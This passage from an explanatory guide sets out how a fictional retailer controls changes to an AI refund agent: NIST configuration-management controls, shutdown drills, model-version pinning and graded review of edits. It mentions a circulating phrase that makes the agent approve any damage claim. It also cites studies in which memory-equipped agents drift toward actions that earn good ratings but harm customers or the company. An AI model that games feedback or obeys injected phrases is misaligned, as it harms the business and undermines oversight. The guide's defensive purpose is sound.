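| Fraudulent claim | Blocks further automatic refunds, cancels unspent credits and keeps the evidence |

Quillfield deals first with customers who lost money, since some of them won't know that it owes them anything. It sets the threshold between small and large overpayments at $50. It doesn't publish the threshold or the details of the fault, because that information would help people exploit the next fault.

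### A shutdown drill

IR-3 requires an organisation to test its incident response, and FedRAMP includes it in its Moderate and High baselines. NIST's examples of tests range from checklists to full simulations. Quillfield runs a simulation in the live system, at a quiet hour, before stage 4 and every six months afterwards. It creates ten test customers with two $95 orders each, paid with company cards. A script then requests one refund a minute. The refunds stay within the per-order and per-customer caps but should set off the dollar-rate alarm. Quillfield turns off automatic shutdown during the drill to test how its staff respond.

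| Time since the first false refund | Target |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | The alarm reaches the duty manager |
| 20 minutes | She switches off automatic payments |
| 21 minutes | The refund service refuses a request that carries a valid token |
| 35 minutes | Staff have a list of held refunds, with any unknown results checked at the processor |
| 1 hour | Clerks are deciding requests from the form |
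| 4 hours | The accountant has identified every test customer and the amount each received |

In a real attack at full speed, stopping payments after 21 minutes would limit the loss to $2,100. The targets are guesses until the first drill, and Quillfield should expect to miss some of them.

The organiser also freezes the agent's application halfway through the drill and forbids anyone to restart it. If the duty manager needs the application to stop the refunds, the drill fails even if she meets every time target. The organiser should run another drill while the usual duty manager is on holiday, because her replacement may not know that the switch exists.

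## Controlling changes to the model, instructions, policy and tools

Quillfield's test results apply only to the version it tested. If someone rewrites the agent's instructions a week after the chief financial officer signs, the agent paying refunds is no longer the one she authorised. The Configuration Management family of SP 800-53 covers such changes. FedRAMP's *Configuration Management (CM)* reproduces the full wording, which this table shortens.

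| Control | What it requires | What Quillfield does | NIST baselines |
|---|---|---|---|
| CM-2, baseline configuration | Keep a current, documented version of the approved system and review it at set intervals and whenever components change | Approves the model, texts, limits and code together as one numbered *release* | All three |
| CM-3, change control | Decide which changes need approval, review them, and keep records of the decisions | Grades each change by its effect on money | Moderate and high |
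| CM-3(2), testing | Test and document a change before completing it | Reruns the agent's test cases | Moderate and high |
| CM-4, impact analysis | Analyse the effects on security and privacy before making a change | Estimates the extra refunds and checks them against every cap | All three |
| CM-5, access restrictions | Define and enforce who may make changes | Separates author from approver and gives the agent no write access | All three |
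| CM-6, settings | Use the most restrictive settings that still let the system do its work, and approve exceptions | Turns off memory, web search and unused tools | All three |
| CM-14, signed components | Refuse to install chosen software without a valid digital signature | Loads only signed releases | None |

trackr.live's *CM — Configuration Management* notes that CM-14 enters only if an organisation adds it. Quillfield does so because an intruder on its servers could otherwise swap one text file and change who gets a refund. It can't check the model in the same way if a provider hosts it, because Quillfield never receives the model's files.

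### What belongs in the baseline configuration

NIST's explanation of CM-2, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *NIST 800-53 CM-02* reproduces, includes "operational procedures" in a baseline configuration. For a refund agent, the procedures are mostly ordinary text. *AI Assurance* (2026) calls a prompt a "behavioural specification", because it defines what the model should do and a different model may interpret it differently. Quillfield's list therefore covers much more than code:

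| Item | A change that could affect money |
|---|---|
| Model version and settings | A new version accepts "barely used" as "unused" |
| System instructions | Someone adds "be generous with upset customers" |
| Refund policy text | The return window becomes longer |
| Help articles the agent can retrieve | An article gives a new cause for dents |
| Tool definitions | The amount field changes from "price paid" to "amount requested" |
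| Caps | The automatic limit rises from $100 to $150 |
| Approval rules | Credits above $20 no longer wait for a person |
| Token scopes | A token for reading orders also allows credits |
| Stored memory | The agent starts using notes from earlier chats |
| Application and policy-check code | A date test counts from dispatch instead of delivery |

The list should also include the search software that selects the help articles and the instructions for any separate model calls that sort messages or summarise long chats.

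Changes to help articles are the easiest to overlook. Suppose a customer reports a dented stockpot on Monday. The application finds an article on pan care and adds it to the model's input. According to the article, dents usually come from knocks in the kitchen, so the agent refuses the refund. On Tuesday a copywriter changes the sentence to "Dents can happen in transit." Another customer sends a similar photo and the same message, and the agent refunds $80. The policy check permits the refund because the order and delivery date are valid and the amount is within the caps. An engineer looking for the cause would find no change in the code.

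Quillfield therefore gives the agent a frozen copy of the articles with each release. A copywriter can still edit the website, but the agent doesn't get the edit until the next release. In the meantime, a customer might read a rule on the website that the agent contradicts, as happened in the Air Canada case. To prevent this, Quillfield publishes articles about refunds on the website and in the agent's release at the same time.

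### When the provider changes the model

Quillfield can control its own articles, but it usually rents the model from a provider. A *pinned version* is a single release that the application names in every request. A *moving alias*, usually a name with "latest" in it, lets the provider substitute a newer release without Quillfield changing anything. Quillfield pins the version because an alias would defeat CM-2.

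A pinned model version works only until the provider retires it. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice before a publicly released model is retired. On November 23, 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.5 would retire on January 22, 2027, after which requests to it will fail. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for generally available models and three for specialised variants, but previews may get as little as two weeks, and safety or compliance concerns can shorten any of these periods. OpenAI gave only three months' notice for GPT-4.1, which shuts down on January 14, 2027, and its list of deprecations gives no reason.

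Sixty days is too short for Quillfield's staged release, which takes 112 days from the start of the shadow run to the full $100 cap. So Quillfield starts testing a likely replacement when it comes out, without waiting for the retirement notice. If testing starts late, the new model has to begin with lower caps, and staff have to handle anything above them.

Providers also change the interfaces and services around their models. Anthropic removed the "temperature" setting, which controls how random the output is, from the October 21, 2026 version of its interface. Applications that still send the setting to that version get an error. OpenAI scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts to end on November 30, 2026, and told customers to move their prompts into their own code. Quillfield keeps its instructions and test cases in its own system for this reason.

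Pinning a model's name may not guarantee identical behaviour either. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) report in *Test Before You Deploy* that routing errors at Anthropic in August 2025 affected up to 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, although customers' connections to it hadn't changed. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports a strong effect in eight runs of a dated GPT-4o version in May 2026, but none in eight identical runs in June. The researchers inferred that OpenAI had updated the model without saying so, but this is one small case and a fault elsewhere in the service could also explain it.

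Differences between versions can be large. An earlier study cited by Chishti and colleagues found that the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. One likely reason is that the later version added formatting around its code, which a person would ignore but a program can't. In Chishti and colleagues' own trial of seven Claude models on 25 programming prompts, database and login functions mostly stayed stable, while outputs that had to follow a strict format changed more. The trial was small, and the researchers ran it by hand in a web chat where they couldn't hold the version or settings constant.

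A newer model can also do better on average but worse on particular cases. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) found no general warning sign of which cases would get worse. Retesting only the cases that look vulnerable is therefore unsafe, so Quillfield reruns all of them. It sets separate pass marks for amounts, damage claims and messages about money so that an improvement in one can't hide a decline in another.

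When a provider won't hold a version fixed, Quillfield has several options:

- It can run the same 20 test cases every morning. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends such "canary" cases, along with alarms on live measurements. Twenty cases would miss small changes but could reveal a large one before most customers write in.
- It can keep a second, fully tested model ready. If the first changes or disappears, the application switches to the second, or to a form and staff if neither passes.
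- It can pay for longer access. OpenAI says some customers may be able to get dedicated capacity after a model's shutdown date.
- It can run a model with downloadable files on its own servers. Quillfield could then keep the same version for years and check the files against a stored hash, as CM-14 intends. But it would have to maintain the servers, and the model might judge claims less well.

Cloud platforms need a separate check because their schedules can differ from the model developer's. The third-party tracker *OpenAI API Changes & Updates* reported that Microsoft would automatically upgrade some GPT-4o customers from March 9, 2026. An automatic upgrade is more dangerous for refunds than a shutdown because the agent keeps issuing them after the model changes, while a shutdown stops the agent and someone notices.

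*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent whenever its provider releases a new model version, until the agent passes its checks again. This is excessive if Quillfield's pinned version still runs, but appropriate if the version in use has changed without notice, because nobody has tested the agent that is now issuing refunds and credits.

### Extending the return window from 30 to 45 days

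Quillfield refunds unused goods if the customer returns them within 30 days of delivery. The head of support wants to extend the limit to 45 days and files a change request.

To extend the return window from 30 to 45 days, an engineer first searches the current release for "30 days" and finds it in three rules: the return window, the deadline for reporting damage, and the $200 limit per customer in 30 days. Only the return window should change, but replacing every "30" with "45" would also loosen the damage deadline and tighten the customer limit. The change affects the refund policy, the system instructions, three help articles, one tool description and the date test in the policy check. Staff also have to update a form outside the release that they use during a shutdown. The model, caps, approval rules and token scopes stay the same.

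#### The impact analysis

Quillfield expects 60 more requests a day for $100 or less, averaging $28. These would add $1,680 to automatic refunds, bringing the total on a normal day to $25,480, still under the $30,000 cap. Staff would get about ten more large requests a day, averaging about $240 each, which would add $2,400. Refund requests would rise from 6% of orders to about 6.4%. The total cost is at most $4,080 a day, less whatever Quillfield can recover by reselling the goods.

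The analysis also shows a side effect of the change. Under the old rule, all returns from one delivery fell within a single 30-day period, so the $200 limit covered them all. With 45 days, a customer could get $200 back in the first week and another $200 in the sixth. Quillfield accepts this because customers must send the goods back for ordinary returns. The change doesn't affect privacy, since the agent reads the same order data as before.

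#### The retest

CM-3(2) requires a test before the change is complete. Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi's *CM-3(2) Testing, Validation, and Documentation of Changes* reproduces NIST's guidance that testing shouldn't interfere with live operations. Quillfield therefore uses copied order data and the processor's test mode, which moves no money. It adds cases for days 30, 31, 45 and 46, then compares the old and new releases on its 200 existing cases.

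*RADE* (2026) offers a simple measure for this comparison, the share of requests on which two consecutive versions choose different outcomes:

D = cases with a different outcome ÷ cases tested

The releases differ on 16 of the 200 cases, so D is 8%. Some of that is randomness, because running the old release twice gives different outcomes in four cases. People read all 16. Eleven are late returns that the new release correctly grants, and three vary from run to run under both releases. The last two are damage claims reported on day 40, which the new release wrongly accepts.

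The cause is a sentence in a revised help article: "You have 45 days to tell us about a problem." The policy check would have blocked both payments, but only after the agent had promised them. The author corrects the sentence and reruns every test.

D doesn't measure changes in refund amounts. If the old release refunds $28 and the new one refunds $37 because it adds shipping, both outcomes count as "refund" and D doesn't change. Quillfield compares the amounts separately.

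#### Approval and limited release

The finance manager approves the release because she wrote none of it. The release software rejects approval from anyone who edited any part. A security engineer and the person responsible for privacy also take part in the review, because CM-3(4) requires security and privacy to be represented in the group that oversees changes. CSF Tools' *CM-3* lists this requirement in the moderate baseline.

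Quillfield gives every customer the 45-day window on the same day, including customers with existing orders. If it covered only new orders, the first late returns wouldn't arrive for a month. But it phases in the agent's authority to pay. For the first week, staff decide every return from days 31 to 45. CM-4(2) requires a check after the change that the affected controls still work, so a tester submits a day-46 return in the live system and confirms that the policy check refuses it. In the second week, the software randomly sends half of the small late returns to the agent and half to staff.

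Any of these results triggers a rollback:

- the agent pays for a return after day 45, or for damage reported after day 30;
- automatic refunds exceed $28,000 in 24 hours;
- after at least 200 decisions each, the agent grants late returns at a rate more than eight percentage points above the staff's.

By the end of the second week, the agent has granted 193 of 210 late returns (92%) and staff have granted 168 of 210 (80%). The margin of error on the 12-point difference is about 6.5 points, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The random split compares similar customers on the same days, which is much more reliable than comparing January with December, because many people return presents after the holidays.

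The duty manager rolls back to the first week's release, and staff again decide every late return. CM-2(3) requires an organisation to keep earlier versions for this purpose. Quillfield doesn't go back to the 30-day policy, because customers have already bought goods on the promise of 45 days. It planned the first week's release partly to have a safe version to return to. Before each release, it also checks that the previous one doesn't depend on a model the provider is about to retire.

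A third person then reads the conversations without knowing who decided each case. The agent has been accepting pans that customers had used "just once", while staff refused them. Quillfield adds a fixed question about use to the return form and sets the policy check to hold any request where the customer answers yes. This change goes through the same steps.

### Emergency changes

Quillfield can't spend two weeks on a change while it is losing money. Suppose a phrase that makes the agent approve any damage claim spreads online one evening. NIST's explanation of CM-3 includes "unscheduled" changes in change control, but the control has no lighter procedure for emergencies, and CM-4 still requires the analysis before the change.

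Quillfield analyses and tests a short list of emergency changes in advance. The duty manager can, on her own, lower a cap, send all damage claims to staff, remove a tool, or return to the previous release. Each of these changes reduces what the agent can pay. She can't raise a cap or edit the instructions. Even an urgent wording change, such as adding "ignore this phrase" to the instructions, has to pass the tests, because nobody can predict how the model will respond to new text.

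She records the time, the reason and the old setting. The finance manager and an engineer review the change by the end of the next working day. They look for customers whose valid claims the change delayed, decide whether to keep it, and start a normal change for the permanent fix. The emergency setting doesn't expire automatically, because that could restore the weakness before anyone had fixed it.

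### Why the agent can't edit its own rules

The agent only needs to read its instructions. If it could edit its caps, a customer who misled it once could raise the limit for everyone, and the higher limit would remain after the conversation ended. To satisfy CM-5, Quillfield gives the agent's identity no write access to releases, the policy check or the approval rules.

Indirect write access is easier to miss. Many support teams want an agent to draft help articles from resolved complaints. If the software published those drafts automatically, the agent would be writing text that it later followed as policy, and a customer's false claim in one chat could become a rule the agent applied in later chats. Quillfield can let an agent draft articles as long as a person approves them and they go through a release. The same conditions apply to code that AI tools write for the company.

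*Memory* creates the same problem even when nobody edits a document. Some agents store notes on past conversations and retrieve them for similar cases. These notes influence decisions just as instructions do, so the configuration changes after every chat, and tests run a month ago no longer show how the agent behaves.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated a customer service agent with memory for 100 rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then came to associate refunds with good ratings, and its safety fell sharply at round 60. In a second test, the researchers gave seven models invented memories of past actions and feedback in 40 cases from sales, service, medicine and finance. In an average of 71.8% of cases, the models chose actions that had earned good ratings but harmed the customer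 or the company, which they never did without the memories. Warning the models to treat memories only as references reduced the rate to 51.4%.

*MemEvoBench* found a similar pattern when simulated users rewarded risky answers. Across nine models, the share of misled answers rose from 71.6% to 87.8% in three rounds. In both studies, the researchers wrote histories meant to mislead, so the figures don't show how often this would happen at Quillfield. They do show that feedback from satisfied customers is a poor signal for a refund agent to learn from, since customers are usually satisfied when they get money.

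In *MemEvoBench*, a tool that let agents correct their own memories worked better than safety instructions. But such a tool gives the agent more control over its own configuration, which CM-5 is meant to restrict. Quillfield turns memory off instead, and the agent still gets facts about earlier refunds from the ledger. If staff notice a mistake worth learning from, they write a test case and a clearer rule for the next release. Corrections take longer this way, so the agent might repeat a mistake from Monday until the following week.

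### Grading small edits by their effect on money

Reviewing every edit as thoroughly as a change to the return window would be expensive. If a full review takes 12 staff hours and Quillfield makes 30 small wording edits a month, the reviews would take 360 hours a month and cost $9,000 at $25 an hour. Staff would probably avoid the process or stop fixing unclear articles.

Small edits aren't always harmless, though. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* warns that minor variations in a prompt can change a model's output. If an edit raised wrong approvals of small requests by just one percentage point, it would cost $238 a day. The length of an edit is therefore a poor guide to its risk. Quillfield grades each change by what it could do to a payment:

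| Grade | What the change can affect | Example | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing that the agent or policy check reads | Colour of a button | One person records it |
| 1 | Text the agent reads, with no intended effect on payments | Spelling in a help article | Automatic retest and a second person's approval |
| 2 | Who gets a payment or how much, within existing limits | Return window, new model version | Impact analysis, full retest and limited release |
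| 3 | The limits themselves | Caps, approval rules, token scopes, policy-check code | Grade 2 review, two approvers besides the author, and the chief financial officer's signature |

A change takes the highest grade of anything it affects. Changing the return window therefore needs a grade 3 review, because it alters the date test in the policy check. Grade 3 changes need two approvers, following CM-5(4), the NIST control for dual authorisation of changes, which isn't in any NIST baseline. A new model version also needs a shadow run, because it can affect every kind of claim.

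Whoever writes a change proposes its grade, but the test results can raise it. A spelling correction becomes grade 2 if it changes an outcome or an amount by more than ordinary randomness would explain. Running 200 cases eight times costs $80 at an assumed five cents per conversation, far less than the cost of 12 hours of people's time. Quillfield can save more by releasing a week's wording edits together, but it then has to test them separately if the results change.

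The automatic retest can still miss something. If an edit affects one request in 500, a set of 200 independent cases has about a 67% chance of containing no affected requests. Small changes can also add up, so ten edits that each alter 1% of outcomes could together alter 10% without any single comparison looking alarming. Quillfield therefore compares each new release with both the previous release and the last one that had a full review.
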